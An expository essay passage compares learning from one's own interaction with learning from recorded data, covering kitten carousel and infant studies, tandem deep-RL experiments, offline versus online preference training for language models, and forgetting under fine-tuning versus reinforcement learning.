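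Such a gap matters only if the problems people need to solve are large. On a lock with five steps, 16 planned episodes are enough without any feedback, while an interactive learner needs at most 5, which is hardly a difference in kind. With 60 steps, the figures are 2⁵⁹ and 60. Recording 2⁵⁹ episodes at one a second would take about 18 billion years, so in practice nobody could make the log. The gap for the cut-off also grows exponentially with the number of decimal places, but it is often feasible to collect 2,000 labelled points, and few people need twelve decimal places.

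The comparison should also include the best log that someone could have planned. The lottery is a reason to keep better records, but it doesn't prove that a learner has to interact. Xiao and colleagues' theorem and Zanette's are much stronger evidence, because they cover every plan that someone could make without knowing the environment. But they separate data chosen in light of earlier results from data chosen without them, whether live or recorded.

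These are also worst cases, and many real tasks are more forgiving than a lock. If each step had three buttons and two of them worked, random presses would reach the last of 20 steps about once in 2,200 episodes. But successful experiments with logs don't show that real tasks are forgiving. Xiao and colleagues point out that the promising results on standard benchmarks had almost always come from logs of a near-optimal policy with some noise added, which is like recording someone who already knows most of the code. A more informative test would collect logs without such knowledge and measure the share of episodes that gets past each step. If the share keeps falling by the same factor from step to step, the log needed to cover later steps will soon be too long to collect, but if it levels off, a longer log may be all the learner needs.

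## What happens when two learners get the same experience and only one controls it?

The learners in the last section needed long logs because the logs contained different data from what they would have collected themselves. A yoked experiment removes that difference by giving both learners the same data. If a recording could replace interaction for any learner, the two should learn equally well.

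### The kitten carousel

The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens in darkness and put each pair in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and walked freely. Its movements also moved a basket carrying the other kitten, so both saw much the same things as they moved.

Held and Hein then checked whether the kittens put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, and whether they blinked at an approaching object. They also used a *visual cliff*, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface directly under one side and far below the other. The kittens that had walked behaved normally in all three tests, but those that had ridden in the basket did not, and they showed no sign of telling the shallow side of the cliff from the deep one. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has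 to move itself to learn how to guide its movements by sight.

The carousel is an imperfect test of replay because the carried kitten did not get a complete record. The walking kitten could connect each change in the scene with the command it had just sent to its legs. In terms of logged data, the walking kitten received states and actions, while the carried kitten received only states.

Held's work with adults suggests that how a learner controls the experience matters. People who wore prisms that shifted their view sideways adapted if they walked around, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. In a follow-up, Held and Mikaelian let people steer the wheelchair themselves, and they still didn't adapt. Steering let them control what they saw, but it didn't teach them how walking changes the view.

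Other researchers suspected that the passive kittens had paid less attention. In 1970, Hein and colleagues let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The kittens later avoided the cliff when using the eye they had walked with, but not when using the other. A general fear of moving can't explain this result, but a difference in attention still could, if the kittens looked around less while being carried.

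Walk and colleagues tested attention directly in 1988. Some kittens that could not walk watched toy cars race around a track, while others drove a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the two sides of the cliff apart, but kittens with similar exposure to light and less to interest them did not. Several studies also found that people adapted to prisms as well with passive movement as with active movement, or adapted without moving at all. By the late 1970s, the prevailing view was that active movement helps people adapt but isn't essential.

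### Two networks and one stream of games

Software allows a better-controlled experiment, because the passive learner can receive the actions too and inattention can't affect its learning. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes such a version of the carousel experiment, using Atari games.

The learner, Double-DQN, is a neural network that estimates the value of pressing each button in each state. It presses the button with the highest estimate, except on a small fraction ε of steps, chosen at random. It keeps its last million steps in a replay buffer and trains on samples from that buffer.

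The researchers gave two networks the same architecture but different random starting weights. The active network played the game. The passive network trained on the same samples in the same order. It played only in tests, and it did not train on the results. Each run lasted 200 million steps, and the researchers tested both networks after every million. They called the setup a tandem, after the two-person bicycle that only the front rider steers.

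Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been enough for the active one. Fujimoto and colleagues had observed this *tandem effect* earlier. It also appeared in simple control tasks, in miniature versions of Atari games and with a different type of agent. On average across the games, the two networks preferred different buttons in over 75% of the states in the data after 100 million steps. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and these errors grew during training.

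An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in some state the left button is worth 10 points, and the right button and the fire button are worth 4 each. The active network initially estimates the right button's value at 12. It presses the button, gets only 4 points, lowers its estimate and soon settles on the left button. The passive network initially estimates the fire button's value at 12. It learns the correct values of left and right from the shared data, but the active network almost never fires, so the estimate of 12 stays and the passive network fires when it gets to play.

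### Testing three possible causes

Ostrovski and colleagues examined three explanations. One was *bootstrapping*, which means training an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate. When Double-DQN presses a button, it moves the button's value towards:

reward + γ · (estimated value of the best button in the next state)

Here γ is the discount factor. If the passive network overestimates the fire button in one state, the error can spread to every state that leads there. To prevent this, the researchers calculated the passive network's targets from the active network's estimates, so both networks trained towards the same sequence of targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but it still performed badly in all but the easiest games, such as Pong. Bootstrapping evidently makes the problem worse but is not its main cause.

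The next explanation was the distribution of the data. If ε is 1% and there are ten buttons, random presses hit each neglected button about once in 1,000 steps. Making the active network act at random more often brought the passive network's score much closer to the active one's. The researchers also made the game randomly ignore some commands and repeat the previous one instead. This had no substantial effect, as one would expect, because it adds few new actions to the data. Letting the passive network train on a longer stretch of the active network's history helped somewhat, but mostly delayed the gap.

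The last explanation was *function approximation*. A table can store a separate value for every state and button, but a network calculates all its values from shared weights, so correcting one value also changes others. In simple control tasks, the gap between the networks was smaller when they were wider and tended to be larger when they had more layers.

In the Atari games, the passive network used some of the active network's five layers and trained only the rest. It played better the more layers it shared, and when it trained only the last layer, it matched the active network. More training on the same data made it play worse, so too little training did not cause its failure.

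The passive network also did much better when it learned to reproduce the active network's estimates for every button, including those the active network hadn't pressed. This closed the gap entirely in some games but not in others. Like the expert's probabilities in the question with three possible answers, these estimates add information about actions that the ordinary record leaves out.

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the tandem effect comes mainly from the combination of a network that generalises wrongly and training data that include few of the cases it gets wrong.

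### How a good policy decays

In another version of the experiment, the passive network could already play at the start. The researchers trained a network in the usual way, made a copy and froze the original. The original went on playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The two started with identical weights, so the data initially came from the copy's own policy. The copy's performance still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games.

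The copy's performance declined more slowly when it trained on the last replay buffer instead. The buffer held only a million steps, but many successive versions of the network had produced them, so it probably included more of the alternatives.

The researchers then had the copy predict the total reward that followed each recorded action, a simpler task that is ordinary supervised learning without bootstrapping. The predictions became accurate on the data, but a policy that pressed the button with the highest predicted reward did as badly as before.

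Suppose the copy correctly values the left button at 10 and the fire button at 9.5. An update for another state happens to raise its estimate for the fire button to 10.5. The frozen network keeps pressing left, so the data contain too few shots to bring the estimate back down. A network in control of the game would fire, gain less than 10.5, and lower its estimate. An error on a button that hardly appears in the data has almost no effect on the average accuracy of the predictions, but it can change which button has the highest estimated value.

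Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data unless the method has strong safeguards. Such safeguards would include penalties like those MILO places on unfamiliar actions.

A further experiment tested how much experience of its own the passive network needs. Both networks played and filled separate buffers, and the passive network trained on a mixture of the two. When 10% to 20% of its data came from its own play, the gap between the networks shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. A mixture of two buffers is also more varied than one, which may account for part of the improvement. Replacing the passive network's own data with the same amount from a third, unrelated network would show how large that part is.

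### Why a complete record was not enough

The passive network received every state, action and reward that the active network trained on, and it still failed. This does not refute the argument from recording, which applies only if the learner starts from the same random numbers. If the passive network had started with the active network's weights, every sample would have changed both networks in the same way. They would have ended up identical, and the passive network would have played just as well without ever controlling anything.

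The active network's mistakes determined which buttons it pressed, so its data contained many corrections to them. The passive network learned from the same data but made different mistakes. The data contained few corrections for those, because the active network had not pressed the relevant buttons often enough.

The failure comes from both the learning algorithm and the logged data. An ideal learner would remain uncertain about the fire button because it rarely appears in the data. Double-DQN estimates a single value for each button, with no measure of how much evidence supports it, and presses the button with the highest value.

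### A passive learner that beats its source

Two years before the tandem experiments, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtained much better results from logs of the same kind of game. They trained DQN, the predecessor of Double-DQN, five times on each of 60 Atari games and saved everything it experienced throughout training. Each run produced a log of 50 million entries. New learners then trained on these logs without playing.

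In the table, a score of 0% corresponds to random play and 100% to the fully trained agent that had produced the log:

| Learner trained on the log | Median score | Games in which it beat the logged agent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, as used to make the log | 83.4% | 17 of 60 |
| DQN with a newer optimiser | 111.9% | 41 of 60 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 of 60 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 of 60 |

QR-DQN estimates the range of rewards that might follow an action, not only the average. Agarwal and colleagues' REM produces 200 estimates of each value and trains random mixtures of them, so no single estimate can drift far on its own. Behaviour cloning did poorly on these logs because most of the recorded play was worse than the final policy.

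The results show that a passive learner can outperform the agent whose experience it learns from, but they conflict less with the tandem effect than they seem to. Only the first row compares a passive learner with an active one that used the same method, and there the passive learner did worse. The other rows compare newer methods with an older one. All the learners in the table also had five times as many training updates as the logged agent.

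The amount of available data also differed. The learners in Agarwal and colleagues' study could draw on the whole history at any time, while a tandem network saw a moving window of a million steps. On five games, Agarwal and colleagues shrank the logs by discarding random episodes. With 10% of the data, or 5 million entries, QR-DQN and REM still played about as well as the fully trained DQN on most of the games. With 1%, or 500,000 entries, they did much worse.

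The quality of the logged play mattered less than one might expect. When the log covered only the first tenth of training, before DQN played well, the new learners still beat the best policy in that log on most games. Early attempts contain many different actions, which the passive tandem networks' data lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues also relied on a little interaction. Their passive learners started to get worse after a certain number of updates, and the researchers used test games to choose the point where each learner performed best. Someone with only a log would have to make that choice without test games.

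### Practising inside a learned model

A learner can also practise inside a model of the environment built from the log, as MILO did. An environment works the same way whoever acts in it, so such a model might serve a passive learner as well as an active one. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DreamerV3, a system that learns a predictive model and trains its policy entirely on imagined episodes.

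One study compared three learners on 31 tasks, which included simulated walking robots, robot arms and simple games. The active learner took a million steps in each task. The tandem learner trained on the same samples in the same order, but started from different weights. The passive learner had the active learner's complete record from the start and sampled it in random order.

In one task, a small ball had to cross a maze from one corner to the opposite one. Only the active learner solved it. For each place the learners visited in their final test, the researchers counted how often it appeared in the record. The median was 650 visits for the active learner, 54.5 for the passive one and 37 for the tandem one. The learners without control had gone into parts of the maze that the record hardly covered.

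Chen and colleagues attribute this to the policy exploiting errors in its model. If the model wrongly predicts that a dead end leads to the goal, the policy learns to go there because doing so earns a high reward in imagined episodes. An active learner then drives into the wall, which improves its model at that point, while a passive learner keeps practising the same imaginary shortcut.

The two learners without control did worse than the active one in many tasks, but not all. In Space Invaders, the passive learner solved the task and learned faster than the active one because it could study successful episodes from the beginning.

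In further tests, the tandem learner performed worse when its starting weights differed even slightly from the active learner's. In another test, it received an exact copy of the active learner's model at every step, so that only the policies differed. It then did almost as well as the active learner on a hopping robot, but remained far behind on a four-legged one. The model was reliable mainly along the routes that the active learner's policy took, and the tandem learner's policy took different ones.

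The researchers also tried training passive learners on different logs. Passive learners did worse with only the second half of the log, when the active learner was already skilled, because skilled play covers fewer states. A log from a learner that sought out whatever its model predicted badly was much more useful, and passive learners trained on it generally did better than the learner that had collected it. On hard tasks, such as making the four-legged robot run, pure exploration produced too much irrelevant data, and a mixture of exploration and work on the task was better.

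As with the Atari games, a small amount of the learner's own experience helped considerably. With 10% self-generated data, the passive learner matched the active learner's performance. The researchers reduced this share to an average of 5.67% by letting the passive learner collect data only when its model did at least 35% worse on its own test episodes than on the recorded ones. That figure excludes the test episodes, of which there are 800 in a full run (four every 5,000 steps), so it considerably understates how much the learner interacted with the environment.

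### People who choose their own examples

Unlike these networks, people can reason about what they haven't seen, so we might expect them to make better use of someone else's data. *Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) compared people who chose examples to learn from with yoked participants who saw the same examples.

MacDonald and Frank, in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the experiment online. Participants learned to tell which of two television channels an antenna received. Antennas varied in size and angle. In the easy version, only one feature mattered. For example, all antennas above a certain size might receive channel 1. In the hard version, the channel depended on a combination of both features. Active learners designed an antenna with the mouse and then saw its channel. Passive learners saw antennas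 that a program had picked at random.

In the easy version, the 25 active participants classified new antennas more accurately than the 27 passive ones. The difference was 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original study. A second experiment, with 196 participants, added yoked learners, who saw the same antennas as the active learners but were less accurate.

Markant and Gureckis attribute the advantage to the match between the examples and the learner's current guess. Suppose one person thinks that size matters and that the boundary lies between 200 and 300. She designs an antenna of size 250, and the answer halves the range. Her yoked partner is wondering whether the angle matters. He sees a series of antennas of nearly the same size, none of which tests his idea. The antennas are equally good evidence for both of them by Bayes' rule, but a person who considers one or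 two hypotheses at a time can't use all of that evidence.

Attention and motivation could also produce the difference, because active participants had to build each antenna, while the others only waited for one to appear and clicked on its label. But Markant and Gureckis point out that the benefit of choosing depended on the structure of the problem. Extra attention should have helped in both versions of the task, yet active learners had no advantage in the hard one, as one would expect if people mostly test rules about a single feature.

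The replication weakens this argument, because MacDonald and Frank found an advantage for active learners in the hard version too. Their experiment was shorter, with two blocks of training instead of eight, and the yoked groups had only 27 and 24 members. In the earlier *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, Markant and Gureckis also found that the advantage depended on learners making the choices themselves. They suggested that active learners consider more hypotheses because they are more engaged, which makes attention part of the explanation rather than an alternative to it.

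People who chose antennas close to the true boundary also did better in the tests. This is weak evidence that good choices cause good learning, because someone who already has a fair idea of the boundary can more easily choose antennas near it. MacDonald and Frank found the link only in the second block, after participants had time to form such an idea.

In a further experiment, 176 people had one block of each kind of training. Those who saw random examples before choosing their own improved more than those who did the reverse, and they chose more informative antennas. Some passive experience seems to help people ask better questions. *Self-Directed Learning*, a review by Gureckis and Markant (2012), argues that learning in which people control the information they get is not just a special case of passive learning, and that it affects what they are able to learn. The antenna experiments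 support this claim for people with limited memory and few hypotheses in mind, but they don't show that the examples lacked anything.

### Live and recorded speech

Small children can influence what an adult does next, even though they don't choose examples to test a rule. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu reported in 2003 that nine-month-old American infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after 12 sessions with Mandarin speakers who read and played with them. Infants who got video or audio recordings of the same speakers and materials showed no learning. The comparison doesn't establish why the live sessions worked, since a person in the room is more interesting than a screen and can also respond to the child.

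Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff separated these explanations in 2014 with a yoked design. They taught new verbs to 36 children aged 24 to 30 months. An adult taught some children in person and others by video chat, while a third group watched a recording of her video chat with another child. The children learned the verbs in person and by video chat, but not from the recording, so the screen alone did not prevent learning. The recording contained the same lesson, but its pauses and replies suited the other child.

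Attention could also explain this result. An adult who replies when a child speaks may hold the child's interest, and she can also wait until the child is looking before she names an action. If the benefit comes from holding the child's interest, an entertaining enough recording might work as well, as the toy cars did for the kittens. If it comes from waiting until the child is looking, no single recording would suit every child, because children look away at different moments.

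## What do language models gain from training on their own output?

A language model that practises by writing gets no response from outside, unlike a toddler on a video chat, who hears an adult's replies, or a program that plays Atari, which receives the game's next screen. The model's actions only add tokens to the text, so the result of each action is predictable in advance. The model also computes the text from its own weights and random numbers, so reading it back provides no new information about the world. Yet language models often improve more from training on text they have just written than from training on a fixed collection of examples, which should not happen if interaction helped only by supplying information.

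### Fixed comparisons and fresh ones

Developers use *preference training* to make a model's responses more like the ones people want. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. In the usual statistical model, each response y has a score r(y), and the chance that people prefer y₁ to y₂ depends on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

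*Offline* preference training adjusts the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the policy itself to score each response as β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀ is the policy before training and β is a constant. Suppose β is 1, and the policy now writes the chosen response twice as often as before and the rejected one half as often. The chosen response then scores log 4, or about 1.39, higher than the rejected one, so the policy in effect predicts an 80% chance that people would choose it. Training changes the policy until such predictions fit the recorded choices.

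*Online* preference training uses the same comparisons to train a second network, the *reward model*, which can score any response. The policy writes new responses, the reward model ranks them without human review, the policy trains on the rankings, and the cycle repeats.

As Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out, this detour can't create information. Let θ stand for what people prefer, D for their recorded choices, and S for the new responses and their rankings. Given the same pretrained model, S depends on θ only through D, so a standard theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

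I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; D)

The mutual information I(θ; D) measures how much D reduces uncertainty about θ. The reward model may lose some of the information in the comparisons, but it can't add any.

### Five explanations for one gap

Online training still works better than offline training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares the two using the same loss function and the same starting policy, which has 770 million parameters. Instead of people, a preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the original comparisons and judged the finished policies. The online policy learned from a smaller preference model trained on those labels.

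Online and offline training both improve a policy at first and later make it worse, as it drifts away from the responses for which the training signal is reliable. The researchers therefore compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting policy, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Online training generally did better at the same distance and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though the difference was small on two.

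They then tested five explanations, one of which was that the online policy trains on more varied responses. The researchers saved every response and ranking from an online run and trained a fresh copy of the starting policy on this log. When trained in the original order, the copy went through the same updates and ended up identical to the online policy, apart from small numerical differences caused by the hardware. This is the argument from recording, applied to a language model. Shuffling the log slightly did no harm, but with more shuffling the policy usually did little better than one trained on the original comparisons.

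The shuffled log has the same contents, so coverage alone can't explain the gap. In the original order, the copy always compares responses that it has just become likely to write. After shuffling, it may compare two polished responses from late in the run before it would write either.

Another explanation was that the original responses were too poor. The researchers replaced them with responses from the finished online policy, but an offline policy trained on these improved only slightly.

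Poor ranking ability does not seem to explain why offline policies write worse responses than online ones. Offline policies ranked at most about 70% of comparisons correctly in training, while preference models ranked between 70% and 90% correctly. But the policies that ranked more accurately did not write better responses. Online policies wrote better responses than offline ones despite ranking the original pairs correctly less than half the time.

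A policy can get better at judging responses without getting better at writing them. Suppose it gives the chosen response and the rejected one a probability of 10% each, and training lowers these to 5% and 1%. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, but it has moved 14 percentage points of probability to responses that nobody compared. Tang and colleagues found that the chosen responses became less likely in all their experiments, and that the drop was largest in offline training.

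To test whether this kind of loss function caused the gap between online and offline training, they trained the policy to imitate the better response of each pair instead. The gap remained on most datasets. With imitation, however, the shuffled log worked about as well as online training, so the importance of order depends on the method. They also tried policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, and the gap narrowed only slowly as size increased.

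Taking at least one response in each pair of the offline data from the starting policy did help. The comparisons then covered text that the policy might write, at least early in training. The models tested were small by today's standards and did not include the strongest ones of 2024.

### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline training lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. When variety is rewarded along with score, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's score. A response with a score of 2 appears about 2.7 times as often as one with a score of 1. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 1, so someone who sees only the policy can recover the one-point difference. If a learner can represent scores and policies equally well, fitting one is as good as fitting the other.

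In one set of experiments, models from the Pythia family learned to summarise text from human comparisons, through either offline or online training. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, and the reward model picked the best and the worst as a new pair. Both versions used DPO, with the same settings and number of updates. The online policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline training, without any new human comparisons.

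Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a good judge can be much simpler than a good writer. In their example of a maze, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the goal without going through a wall, while a policy needs the right direction in every cell. With 100 cells and four directions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies, and it takes 200 yes-or-no answers to identify one. If the learner has a map and only needs to know which cell is the goal, seven answers are enough, and it can then work out the route without further data.

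In the same way, online training first searches for a simple reward model that fits the comparisons, then for a policy that scores well on it. This rules out most policies that would fit the comparisons equally well. Sampling is one way to do the second search. In principle, one could calculate the best policy from the reward model without sampling, but that would require scoring every possible output, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ summaries of 50 tokens.

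If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. In one test, the researchers limited summaries to two words, which makes writing almost as simple as judging. Online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In a second test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that essentially counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a reference summary written by a person. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary, and could then write a perfect summary by copying it. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

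Two-word summaries may leave any method little room for improvement. That objection doesn't apply to the ROUGE-L test, because another pass through the offline data raised the score slightly. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked its best summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which also fits the explanation.

If this explanation is right, the gap would disappear with unlimited comparisons, because the data would determine what to write in every situation. The advantage would therefore be one of sample efficiency. The explanation also can't account for everything Tang and colleagues found. Their policy learned less from a shuffled log than from the online run, even though the log contained the same verdicts from the same judge. With their main loss function, the policy needed a good judge and also had to receive the verdicts at the right stage of its training.

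### Learning a new task without losing old ones

Training on a new task often damages a model's existing abilities, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Supervised fine-tuning on recorded answers improved performance on the new task but caused large losses on unrelated tests, whereas reinforcement learning preserved nearly all the model's old abilities.

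They explain this by the many ways of doing a task well. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are correct. Reinforcement learning samples from these answers and rewards the correct ones. In the simplest case it removes A and leaves B and C in their old proportions, at 75% and 25%. A log might contain only C. The table gives the divergence of each result from the original policy:

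| Final policy | Accuracy | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| B 75%, C 25% | 100% | log(1/0.4) = 0.92 |
| Always B | 100% | log(1/0.3) = 1.20 |
| Always C | 100% | log(1/0.1) = 2.30 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding a model's wrong samples leaves the distribution closest to the original among all those that are perfectly accurate. Under further conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward also ends at the closest perfectly accurate policy that the model can represent. They found that how far a model diverges from the original on the new task predicts how much it forgets. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods in a small image-recognition experiment, and 71% in the language models.

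Reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning in its objective as well as its data, because it usually also lowers the probability of wrong answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair penalised wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers caused little forgetting, and both that used outside answers caused much more. The penalties made little difference.

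Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, came to the same conclusion with other models and tasks. The table shows their results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on correct answers from a model with 70 billion parameters, or trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to each question. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

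| New task | Fine-tuning: new task | Fine-tuning: other tasks | GRPO: new task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Countdown (arithmetic) | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |

Chen and colleagues also tested how recently the model must have produced its training data. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote a new set at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. A few rounds of data collection therefore gave most of the benefit of continuous interaction. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which covers training models to reason more briefly, likewise attributes the gains to the use of the model's current output, not to a complicated objective.

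The two groups disagree about the cause. Chen and colleagues report that divergence from the original model did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. But Shenfeld and colleagues have strong evidence that the model does not have to produce the data itself. In the image experiment, they calculated which correct labels would change the network least and fine-tuned it on those, and it forgot less than with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. Training on a log can therefore preserve old abilities if the logged answers are close to what the model would have written.

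### How far recorded answers can go

Such logs also weaken the common claim that reinforcement learning generalises while fine-tuning memorises. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons gave fine-tuning far less data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning, where reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per question improved its mathematics about as much but transferred less well.

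However, reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each question. When the researchers fine-tuned on the same number of correct answers, about 39,000, the results nearly matched reinforcement learning on the other kinds of reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same total number of attempts, about 138,000, did as well as reinforcement learning, even though most had the wrong final answer. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong attempts still contain useful steps. Larger logs also included more of the rare solution methods.

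Training on the best log worked better than reinforcement learning. But 90% of the log's answers came from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and 10% came from a larger model. Most of the log therefore depended on earlier interactive learning.

The same caution applies to *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer hard questions by searching the web. The training used 33,000 recorded searches and 21,000 preference pairs, without online reinforcement learning. On a Chinese-language test of web research, the model scored 26.6, compared with 25.5 for WebSailor-32B, a system four times its size trained with reinforcement learning. It beat WebExplorer, a model of its own size also trained with reinforcement learning, on three of six tests and lost on the other three. In the paper's comparisons, a 30-billion-parameter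 system's score on the Chinese-language test rose from 28.3 to 44.1 with reinforcement learning, while a smaller system's fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

OffSeeker is good evidence that a model doesn't need costly online training of its own. But other models used the live web to produce the recorded searches it trained on, and its preference pairs compared searches that OffSeeker itself made after the first stage of training. Its training therefore included one round of interaction, by the count used earlier.

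Whether a model learns more from its own output than from other models' output depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) used DPO to train models on pairs of responses that came either from the model itself or from a pool of other models. When a Llama model was trained on its own responses, its win rate was 5.7 percentage points higher on mathematics and 7.0 higher on coding than when it was trained on the others, but about 3 points lower on creative writing and personal recommendations. An equal mixture gave the best overall results. For one model, the mixture produced a win rate of 20.6% on a general test, compared with 15.2% for its own responses alone and 14.2% for the others alone. Responses from other models may help because they include good ideas that the model would rarely produce itself.

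*Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps ordinary fine-tuning but first uses sampling to turn the recorded answers into text closer to what the model would write.

### New facts, better practice and smaller changes

These results involve different benefits, and only one of them is new information:

| Benefit | Example | New information? | When could a log provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact from outside the model | A program the model wrote fails its tests | Yes | If it records verdicts on attempts like the model's |
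| Better-placed training effort | A comparison of two responses that the model is now likely to write | No | If its entries suit the model at each stage |
| A smaller change to the model | Learning the correct answer closest to its usual one | No | If someone selects answers the model already finds likely |

Outside information can come from a person, a tool or a *verifier*, which is a program that checks answers. If a model solves a problem half the time, each right-or-wrong verdict provides one bit of information. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, a verdict provides only 0.08 bits on average, because failure is nearly certain. A web page can provide much more than either verdict. An ideal reasoner may learn nothing from a verifier's verdict on a proof, since the proof's validity follows from the rules of logic. A real model can still learn from the verdict because it can't work out everything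 that follows from what it knows.

In the main experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues, the reward models learned from the same comparisons as the offline policies, so they supplied no such facts. The gains in those experiments must come from better use of the data. In the experiments on forgetting, both the method being tested and the fine-tuning it was compared with used verified answers, so extra facts are unlikely to explain why one caused less forgetting.

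### Is human data enough?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect new facts to matter most. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience. They think imitating people can produce competent systems but is unlikely to go further on its own. Crouse (2025) reports in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* that they argue the knowledge available from human data in mathematics, coding and science is close to its limit. The data from an agent's own experience, by contrast, improves as the agent does. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect this data eventually to dwarf the human data that systems use today.

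They use "experience" to mean data from an agent's interaction with its environment, which excludes a model's unchecked writing. Their argument is strongest for questions that no person has answered but that such interaction can settle, such as whether a new proof is valid or a new material conducts electricity. No collection of human text contains those answers, however well a learner uses it.

One reply is that records supply most of what later interaction uses. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model writes. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, while a model that solves it once in ten has a 57% chance. Shenfeld and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as reweighting outputs that the original model already gave some probability. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement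 Learning* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning on records is essential when a model can't produce enough correct answers by itself. In the padlock experiment described earlier, most of the skill also came from the experts' log.

The choice of records also affects what reinforcement learning can add. In an example from *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), fine-tuning on varied examples led to a score 5% lower than repeating a smaller set, but almost 6% higher after reinforcement learning. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) found that the more a model had trained on recorded examples, the less reinforcement learning improved it afterwards. Both findings concern fine-tuning and don't measure how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining.

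The reply is convincing that pretraining determines where interactive learning can start, but less convincing that it limits what such learning can achieve. A model that can solve only easy problems may learn enough from them to solve a harder one occasionally, and the verifier can then reward that success. Researchers could test how far this can go by giving the same amount of verified practice to models with different amounts of pretraining. If the models' abilities converged as practice continued, pretraining would have mainly provided a head start. If the differences persisted, pretraining would have set a limit that practice did not overcome.

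## Can interaction teach what people ought to do?

Nobody has a program that checks whether an action is right in the way that a program can check whether a proof is valid. So developers who want a system to behave well train it on records of what people chose, said or approved of. Live corrections might teach it something about right and wrong that those records leave out.

### From what people do to what they should do

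In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that premises that only state what is the case don't imply a conclusion about what ought to be the case. Philosophers call this the *is-ought gap*. Suppose a log shows that every driver on a road exceeds the speed limit by 10 kilometres an hour. The next driver will probably do the same, but concluding that he should requires a further premise, such as "drivers ought to keep pace with the traffic". The log can't show whether that premise is true, because it would contain the same data either way.

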